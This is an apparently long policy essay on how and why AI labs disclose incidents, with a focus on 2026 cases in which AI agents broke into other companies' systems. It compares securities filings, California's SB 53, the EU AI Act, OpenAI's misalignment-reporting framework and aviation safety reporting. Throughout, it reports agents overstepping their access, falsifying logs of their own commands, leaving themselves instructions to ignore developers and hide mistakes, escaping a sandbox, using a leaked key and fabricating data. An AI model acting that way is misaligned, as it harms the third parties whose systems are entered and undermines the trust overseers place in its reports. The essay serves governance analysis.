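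A clean record is also hard to prove. Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on good companies being able to show that they are good, and Dye acknowledged that his results also assume that outsiders can verify announcements. A lab can announce that it searched its logs and found nothing, but outsiders would have to trust the search, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. If safe labs gain little by speaking, outsiders can't conclude much from a lab's silence.

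The theory's most worrying gap is that it takes q as given. A lab decides how carefully to search, and it may prefer not to know if it expects trouble from whatever it finds. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they feared that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or shutdowns. A company that never looks can avoid those consequences without hiding anything. Anthropic's behaviour in July is evidence against this concern, since it started searching within two days of OpenAI's post, before it could have known that the results would be tolerable.

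### Do labs publish to help defenders?

Labs usually say they publish so others can protect themselves. The best evidence for this motive is the parts of their accounts that made them look worse. OpenAI described three warnings that had failed to stop its agents, and Anthropic revealed that it had left out training exercises that might have restrained Mythos 5. Other labs can learn from these admissions, and both companies could have explained the break-ins without them. Anthropic also contacted Irregular and the victims before it told the public, as a company would if it cared about closing the weakness.

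The omissions are the best evidence against the idea that labs publish to help defenders. OpenAI's August report left out the wiki, which officials already knew about if Reuters' sources were right, and Google saw no need to publish. A wish to help defenders seems to explain how much OpenAI and Anthropic revealed once they decided to publish. It explains the timing less well, because OpenAI released its most useful details weeks after Hugging Face had made silence impossible.

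### Do they publish to influence the rules?

A lab that wants rules for the whole industry can use vivid evidence of danger to argue for them. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will take further steps to slow development only if they also apply to its rivals. The FTC chairman assumes the same motive in complaining about the industry's warnings.

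Incident reports can affect legislation, as the AI Kill Switch Act suggests. But that bill would give federal officials emergency powers over developers like OpenAI, so a developer seems unlikely to admit to a break-in to encourage it. Anthropic's experience also suggests that speaking out wins little favor in government. According to Newsbeast, the company told investors that its executives' positions and statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. A lab might still hope for better rules in the long run, but no document or witness has yet shown that a lab published any of the 2026 accounts for this reason.

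### Do they publish to keep their staff?

Labs compete for a small number of researchers, and Anthropic's prospectus listed the loss of key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News. Some of those researchers joined because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI. After Anthropic's alignment lead publicly warned that there was no plan, The State of AI, a small website, argued that a lab that deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously will occasionally produce people who act on that concern. A lab that hid a break-in from the public would have to ask such people to keep it secret.

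This guess about motives is reasonable, but there is very little direct evidence for it. Some insiders care enough to talk, as shown by the people who told Reuters about resistance to a wider investigation at OpenAI, although OpenAI denied part of their account. A proper test would involve asking departing researchers whether secrecy had influenced them, or comparing resignations at labs that published with those at labs that didn't.

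### Are alarming reports a kind of advertising?

Critics made this accusation before any of the 2026 break-ins. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-sponsored Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, which was misuse by people rather than a containment failure. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) described "a little bit of bragging" in the announcement and suggested that Anthropic rather enjoyed being first. Anthropic had emphasised that the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human hacker could match. It said it published for "threat sharing", because it expected others to copy the methods.

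The accusation exposes a weakness in the economic theory, which assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. A break-in is bad news about a lab's control over its models, but it can also show how capable they are. The same disclosure may therefore worry a regulator and impress a customer who wants a strong security tool. Critics could cite OpenAI's post of 21 July, which called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and reported that the models had found a previously unknown software flaw.

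Later accounts are harder to explain as advertising. A company trying to sell hacking ability would not reveal that its model had accidentally cut off its own target, and a business customer who reads that a model deleted a stranger's account has little reason to buy it.

Anthropic's prospectus is a further test of whether labs disclose dangers to show off, because investors were the audience most likely to pay for impressive capabilities. It gave 93 pages to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, so the length alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was advertising a dangerously powerful product. thezvi, who went through the document closely, concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down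 "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. The State of AI argues similarly that no bank selling a company's shares wants alarming headlines beforehand, and that companies spend money to suppress them. On balance, a little pride probably affects how labs word their announcements, but it doesn't explain well why they publish embarrassing ones.

### What listed companies tell investors

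Companies publicly traded in the United States have less choice about what to disclose. They must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so harm to others counts only if it is likely to hurt the company too.

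Actual incidents almost never appear in these filings. Chincholikar and Chawla looked in them for 307 AI incidents at 21 listed companies and could identify 7, or about 2%. A later paper puts the rate of incident-specific disclosure in their study at 1.3%, or about four incidents, presumably because the two figures use different criteria.

That later paper is much larger. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had warned of the relevant type:

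| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The test is generous because a company passes if it has warned that its AI might produce false information, even if it never mentions the time this happened. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After another 23 incidents, they revised a warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already led to harm.

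General warnings have become more common. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the company's disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may benefit from such warnings without admitting to an incident. A study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Companies therefore have a reason to warn that AI agents could hack someone, but not to disclose that one of their own agents already has.

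Disclosure also depends on the kind of harm. Filings had already covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, in which a system breaks, makes errors or comes under attack, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers think this is because system failures cost the company money, while nobody in particular can sue over harms to society. They also suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. By that standard, Google could break into three other companies' systems without having to tell its shareholders.

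The study has some limits. Two Claude models did most of the sorting, although a human coder agreed closely with the main one on a sample of 100 incidents. The incidents come mainly from press coverage, so any that companies successfully hid are missing here too. Private companies file no such reports, so the study excludes OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

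### What the prospectuses contain

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October, describes the 2026 break-ins on page 48 of 335, according to *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular. Anthropic acknowledged that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours of active work. It also described the January case, in which the model got in with a stored password. Anthropic did not name the victims but said it had notified all of them.

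That is far more specific than the typical filing in either study. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* wrongly called the failures "previously undisclosed". Anthropic had published all four by 9 September. The headline could also lead readers to connect the break-ins with a delay of more than a month in training a new model. Anthropic attributed that delay to the need for better protection against theft of its technology.

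The two newspapers report the cause Anthropic gave investors, a configuration error that left the tests connected to the internet. Neither mentions the biased reasoning and recklessness that Anthropic had found in its models in September. Anthropic also told investors it had no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight or coordinate with one another. That is consistent with the September findings, but an investor who read only the newspapers' summaries would be left with roughly the explanation that Anthropic gave in July and later withdrew. Elsewhere in the prospectus, however, Anthropic warned that its most capable models had become better at concealing goals it had not given them.

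Anthropic was not free to omit a material risk, so the theory of voluntary disclosure can't explain page 48 very well. It had some freedom over how much detail to give, but leaving out break-ins it had already made public would have risked lawsuits without keeping anything secret. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration effective on 18 November, so its future incidents will be subject to the rules for listed companies.

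OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed a confidential draft about seven weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so that version can't have described the attack. The SEC also keeps any later amendments confidential at this stage. Sam Altman has ruled out a share sale in 2026. According to SmartAsset, OpenAI must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Outsiders can then check whether it includes the German wiki and Medicare portal incidents, which others were the first to make public.

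## What must labs report, and to whom?

Securities law protects investors, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have separate public-safety rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The Californian and European rules were already in force when the break-ins came to light in July 2026. Both require labs to report certain incidents to officials, but neither requires them to tell the public.

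### The rules side by side

| Rule | What a lab must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident": mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary |
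| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No report |
| The EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | No report |
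| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A framework similar to California's | — | — | — |

A dash marks a point on which Illinois may differ from California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, and argues that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the paper's contributors now works at the Californian office that receives the incident reports, and another at Anthropic.

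In Europe, Article 55 legally binds every company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice and follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duty to report serious incidents, but it has not accepted the code's fixed deadlines.

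The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can sue over such a failure. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained that power only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

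### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face breach

California decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The wording of the law explains why. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

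- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

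A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents did both at Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

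A lawyer could argue that the second category also covers smaller harms, because it mentions "harm" without giving an amount. This argument is weak because the amount is part of the definition of the risk, so an incident that caused only a few weeks of repairs would hardly count as a risk of billion-dollar damage materialising.

The fourth category comes closer, because it does not require any harm. The outside investigators found that some of the agents had falsified records of their own commands. ExploitGym tested whether agents could attack software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. But the falsifications were only small tests, and the state would have to find that the deception showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. Reasonable officials could disagree about that, which is a problem because a lab is supposed to be able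 to tell within 15 days whether it has to report.

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Legislators therefore considered near misses and excluded some of them.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required labs to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases in which a model acted without a user's request. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have given him a better argument for requiring a report on the Hugging Face breach, but officials would still have had to decide whether the breach made a much larger disaster more likely.

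SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about dangerous behaviour inside a lab. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI's summary for the summer may have covered the breach, but the law keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders can't check.

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident. Hugging Face and the researchers who found the German wiki could have done this. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The same narrow definition of a critical safety incident applies to both.

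### Anthropic's break-ins and the wiki posts

The other two cases are further from California's threshold. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, and Anthropic told investors it had no evidence that its models had tried to evade oversight. The agents on the wiki were a nuisance to its administrator but did not break into anything.

The European rules are harder to apply. Under the code, labs have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a break-in at another company would normally count as one. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. A lab could therefore argue that the Act requires a report only if the attack caused one of the harms listed in that definition.

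Some of Anthropic's cases might meet even that stricter test. In January a model read one person's personal information, and Opus 4.7 copied users' chat histories. If those people were in the EU, these incidents may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Anthropic has not named the victims, so outsiders can't check whether they were in the EU.

OpenAI reported the wiki posts to the European Commission, although The Next Web found that they fit none of the code's categories cleanly. OpenAI may have read the rules broadly or wanted to be on good terms with the regulator. Either way, labs may report more than a strict reading requires, at least when the report stays private.

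| Case | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? | Covered by OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to the state; the deception category is arguable | Probably, if the rules reach the models involved | Yes |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Probably not | Arguable, and different for each model | Probably |
| Wiki posts | No | Doubtful, but OpenAI filed a report | No |

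The last column refers to OpenAI's 22 August proposal. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as asking the state to require that models in training or testing be monitored for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That standard would fit the summer's break-ins much better than a threshold of 50 casualties, and the word "could" means it would also cover near misses.

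Engadget calls the proposal a surprising reversal because OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024. This seems to confuse two bills, since legislators didn't introduce SB 53 until January 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more carefully describes the new position as a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of conflicting state rules but never named SB 53.

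The proposal also deals with a weakness in every deadline in the first table. California's 15 days start at discovery and the code's limits start when a company becomes aware, so the deadline never starts for a lab that doesn't search its logs. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August. No reporting deadline would have led to earlier discovery, but a duty to monitor might have.

Deadlines would have made little difference to the labs that were already publishing. If California's limit had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic until 8 August to report its first three, but both had published by then. Google learned of its cases in late July and would have had to report them by about mid-August, a month before it confirmed them, but only to the state.

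### Do the rules reach a model that never leaves the lab?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never released. California's SB 53 covers that model if OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train it, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, whether or not the model is released. The official reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

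On one reading, the EU AI Act doesn't apply to an experimental model that attacks a company from inside a lab's test, however much damage it does. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, and it excludes research, testing and development before then. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI hadn't planned to test anything on Hugging Face.

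The opposite reading relies on Article 55 itself, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's *development* as well as from its sale or use. A provider can't do that if it ignores everything that happens before release. This argument is weaker for a prototype that never reaches a customer than for a model the company later sells, because the company may never legally become the prototype's "provider".

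The Hugging Face case might not depend on the answer. The remaining agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, its part in the attack could bring the incident within the rules. Similarly, Anthropic's cases involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are easier to bring under the Act than those involving the research model, which Anthropic had not released, or the early version of Opus 4.6 that broke in during January.

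OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with both SB 53 and the European code. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The framework doesn't list those cases. An agent that takes over a package server to reach the internet could well be one, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can decide which cases it covers.

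### OpenAI's voluntary framework

The wiki posts showed that the largest gap in these laws is misbehaviour that causes no serious harm and involves no break-in. After the researchers' report, OpenAI admitted that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents and not only the "misalignment properties of our models", as quoted by Gizmodo. An incident is a specific event, such as what one agent did to a website on 16 June, whereas a paper on how often a lab's models cheat in an experiment describes a property.

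On 16 September the company published its answer, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Cases | Time limit for a public report |
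|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally involving third parties | None fixed |

OpenAI's reviewers establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. They also decide whether to disclose it publicly. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside OpenAI.

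The short deadlines mostly apply to the incidents that outsiders least urgently need to hear about. Labs must report a model hiding a mistake in its own notes sooner than a model breaking into a company. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been a large investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Nearly all the other cases in this summer's record also affected a third party and would probably have had the longer deadline too.

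A slower track makes sense because a victim needs time to close the weakness before the public learns of it. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete, which would be the best solution if it does so routinely. Its 21 July post was such a notice. But OpenAI also lets security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations delay the details, and "legal" could cover almost anything while a company faces lawsuits.

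Fried and Sabin don't say when the six-day and twelve-day limits start. If they start when an employee flags a case, they are demanding. If they start only after the reviewers have chosen a track, a case could wait for months without anyone missing a deadline.

The framework addresses a failure that contributed to the Hugging Face breach. On-call staff knew about the agents' message board, but the news didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response. Under the new procedure, any of those staff could have sent the case to the safety teams, but only if they had thought it worth flagging.

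### Is the framework binding?

OpenAI calls the framework voluntary, and no regulator approved it. The company writes the criteria, applies them and can change them. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. OpenAI is in effect admitting that the present criteria leave a good deal to judgement.

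SB 53 offers a way to make such a promise enforceable. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that includes how it responds to critical safety incidents, and California can fine it for failing to follow that framework. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company promises to determine whether the law requires it to report an incident and, if so, to report it to the authorities by the deadline. It promises only to consider whether any other outreach, including under voluntary commitments, is advisable. If OpenAI copied its six- and twelve-day limits into that framework, the attorney general could probably enforce them. As long as they remain in a separate voluntary document, missing one is unlikely to violate SB 53.

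Voluntary statements can still have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A lab that voluntarily published an incident report and played down such a risk could therefore be in more legal trouble than one that published nothing. The exception should protect an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's July explanation of why its models broke in.

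### What OpenAI has published under it

The six initial reports describe behaviour that outsiders would have struggled to find. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own task summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another case, several agents were told to complete a workbook using only local files. When they had trouble sharing it, one uploaded it to a public hosting service and sent the others a link.

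The reports also show how long such cases had been waiting. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered most of them:

- It discovered the altered summaries on 9 August, 38 days before publication.
- It discovered on 9 July that models in training were leaving themselves instructions to hide mistakes, 69 days before publication.
- It discovered at least three other cases on 25 May, 114 days before publication. They include a model that used a leaked key and made up data, and one that uploaded a file about lakes so that it could cite it.

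The earliest incident took place in October 2025, and the public heard about it almost a year later. OpenAI used to hold such findings until it had several to publish together. It now says it will report cases sooner, even before it has fully corrected the behaviour.

All six delays were longer than the new framework allows for a minor investigation, but they didn't breach it because it didn't exist yet. If OpenAI includes a discovery date in every future report, outsiders can use these delays as a baseline to check whether it has become faster.

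OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and shouldn't be taken as a measure of how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The warning is correct, and the framework does little to make it unnecessary. The company doesn't have to publish every unusual output, so to judge how selective it is, readers would need to know how many cases employees flagged and how many the reviewers decided to keep private.

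Only the six reports of 16 September can be tied to the framework with confidence. Later that month OpenAI also described how an agent had escaped a sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. That case suits the framework well, since it caused no known harm and the company could easily have kept it private. But OpenAI had been publishing accounts of its most serious incidents before it had any framework, so one more account is weak evidence that the framework changed its behaviour.

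OpenAI hopes that other developers will adopt similar standards. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the industry still had no common framework for disclosure. Anthropic, Meta and Google have handled their break-ins case by case, apparently without a comparable public timetable. The Indian Express reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. Anthropic's accounts have been at least as detailed as OpenAI's, so a lab can be open without a written rule. A rule matters more for labs such as Google, which had a justification for not disclosing.

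### Should public reporting be compulsory?

The case for mandatory reporting starts from how unevenly labs disclose incidents. When legislators passed SB 53, they found that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so mandatory, standardised reporting was necessary. Events in the summer of 2026 support that finding. Four labs' models broke into other companies' systems, and the public accounts ranged from Anthropic's long investigation to Meta's short statement. When publication is voluntary, a lab that says little also leaves its more open rivals to take most of the criticism.

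Confidential reporting solves only part of this problem. California may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no general duty to warn other labs. Anthropic discovered its break-ins because it read OpenAI's public post, and it might still not know about them if OpenAI had sent the same information only to the state.

The Next Web reports that Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, whose researchers found agents probing public websites, has argued that AI should meet the same standards as other high-risk scientific research. OpenAI itself wrote, in a passage Kobie quotes, that decisions about AI should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", which a confidential report does not provide.

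The main objection, from Timothy Laseter, is that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. This is persuasive because regulators depend on labs to find most of these incidents and will seldom be able to prove that a lab should have found more.

But a law can require labs to report incidents without punishing them for those incidents. SB 53's reporting rule lets the state fine a lab for failing to report an incident on time, but not for having had one. Other officials could still use the report against the lab, because SB 53 contains no safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that a report won't be used to punish the party that makes it. The attorney general may forward incident reports, and the same office enforces the law and has already subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A lawyer advising a lab would have to assume that a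 frank report could reach a prosecutor.

The objection is therefore a better argument for a safe harbour than against a duty to report. Legislators could protect the report itself, as aviation does with some confidential reports, while leaving a victim free to sue over the break-in. They could also punish concealment more heavily. A maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to deter a company with billions in revenue, especially if its lawyers think admitting the incident would cost more.

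SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law on the grounds that details could threaten public safety or hamper the response. That justifies withholding a working attack method or an unfixed weakness. Once the victim is safe, it is much harder to justify withholding the lab's name, the date and the kind of system its agent entered. A law could require a short public notice with those facts and keep the logs confidential.

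Compulsory publication would also do little good under California's present definition of a critical safety incident. None of the known break-ins of 2026 caused a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It could correctly report no critical safety incidents for a year in which four labs acknowledged break-ins. Outsiders would benefit at least as much from a lower threshold as from a right to read the reports.

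Employees can disclose some incidents that a definition misses, but the law protects them only in part. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger from such a risk, or about a violation of the law. If an incident wasn't reportable, the developer didn't violate the reporting rule by keeping quiet about it. These provisions also don't cover disclosures to a newspaper, which is how the public heard that OpenAI officials had apparently known about the wiki for weeks.

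### The federal bills

The United States has no federal law equivalent to SB 53. Two bills introduced on 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would give the federal government a larger role. The emergency powers in the AI Kill Switch Act would depend heavily on early reports, because officials can't stop a dangerous model they don't know about. That bill is also the kind of measure Laseter worried about, since a lab might hesitate to send a report that could lead to a shutdown order.

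Neither appears to have become law. The report that Singer and colleagues published on 10 November still describes the federal government as grappling with these questions and offers California's experience as evidence for a future policy. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

Opposition makes quick action less likely. The Indian Express names President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who argue that the industry needs no new laws to make its technology safe. OpenAI says it is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. A voluntary channel of that kind could start without Congress, but labs could choose not to use it.

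Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow federal reporting standards instead of the state's if the federal standards are at least as strict. Those standards can come from a law or from guidance, and they don't have to require any report to California. A weaker federal law wouldn't qualify, but Congress could still use one to override SB 53. Federal action could set one national deadline for every lab, or it could result in less reporting than California requires now.

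Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, though others may have private channels. In a country without such arrangements, a company that discovers an AI agent in its systems may have no obvious office to report to, and the lab responsible may have no duty to report the incident.

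## What made other industries report their failures?

Before 1976, a US airline could learn from a near miss without any other airline hearing about it. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

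AI labs were in a similar position in June 2026. Some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were passing messages through a package server, and other labs had no way of finding out.

### Aviation's two channels

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which can't punish pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

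Anyone can send NASA a report, though most come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA stamps the strip of the form with the person's name on it and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. An analyst then removes any other identifying details and alerts the organisations that can fix the hazard. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for the reports and NASA will not give them to the FAA. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars its analysts from continuing to work for the FAA or an airline.

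Accidents go to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them and publishes its findings.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | NASA | NTSB |
| Covers | Near misses and hazards that people choose to report | Accidents and some lesser incidents, about 1,200 aviation cases a year |
| What the public sees | Selected reports with identifying details removed | The facts, the probable cause and safety recommendations |
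| Speed | Urgent hazards go out promptly | Usually 12 to 24 months |
| Legal protection | The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone | Nobody can use the final report in a lawsuit for damages |

A pilot who nearly hits a mountain can explain the mistake in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. An airline can't use the system to keep a crash quiet, because NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

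Reports to the system rose from about 400 a month at first to about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year), according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The growth in reports doesn't show that the danger has increased, and the same is true of counts of AI incidents.

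It is harder to show how many accidents the reports have prevented. NASA credits them with helping to shape several safety rules and procedures, including crew training that accounts for human error, but it acknowledges that nobody can count accidents that didn't happen. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify the reports. They are useful for spotting hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are.

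### What the safe harbour covers

Pilots have two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to take action against them. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
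- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Adding the words "should have known" to the AI reporting deadlines would close the gap in them, because a lab that never read its logs could lose its protection.

A 10-day limit might also have helped at OpenAI. On-call staff recognised the agents' message board on 27 June. If one of them had reported it to an outside body within 10 days, an analyst would have had the report by 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face. But those staff might not have reported it, because they had advised that the run could continue. Lab engineers, who have no licence, also have less personal reason to report than pilots, who may lose theirs if they don't.

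Confidentiality would protect reporters at AI labs much less than it protects pilots. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so removing a name and a few details usually hides the writer. Only a few labs train the most capable models, so a report about hundreds of agents cooperating through a package server would reveal which lab it came from, and perhaps a dozen people there would know enough to have written it. An AI reporting system would therefore have to protect its reporters mainly by law, with a ban on retaliation and on using the report as evidence.

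The five-year condition also suits a pilot better than a company. A lab does so many runs that it could easily have a second violation within five years, and it would then have less reason to report a third. Legislators could instead withdraw the protection when the same control fails twice.

The boundary between the two channels is the hardest part to copy. The obvious equivalent of an accident is an agent entering somebody else's system, and the equivalent of a near miss is an attempt that the sandbox stopped, such as the one at OpenAI on 8 May. Regulators lose little by excluding crashes from the safe harbour because an airline can't hide them, but a lab can often hide a break-in, at least for a while. If a lab got no protection for reporting one, its lawyers might advise it to say nothing. Excluding break-ins would work only if the penalty for concealing one was much larger than for having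 one.

### Investigations that the company does not control

The NTSB has about 400 employees and needs experts from the companies it investigates. NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the agency invites manufacturers, airlines and others to join investigations as "parties". Their specialists help to collect the facts and check the factual reports, which go into a public file. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the conclusions, but they can propose their own findings, which also go into the public file. The NTSB doesn't let companies assign their lawyers to an investigation.

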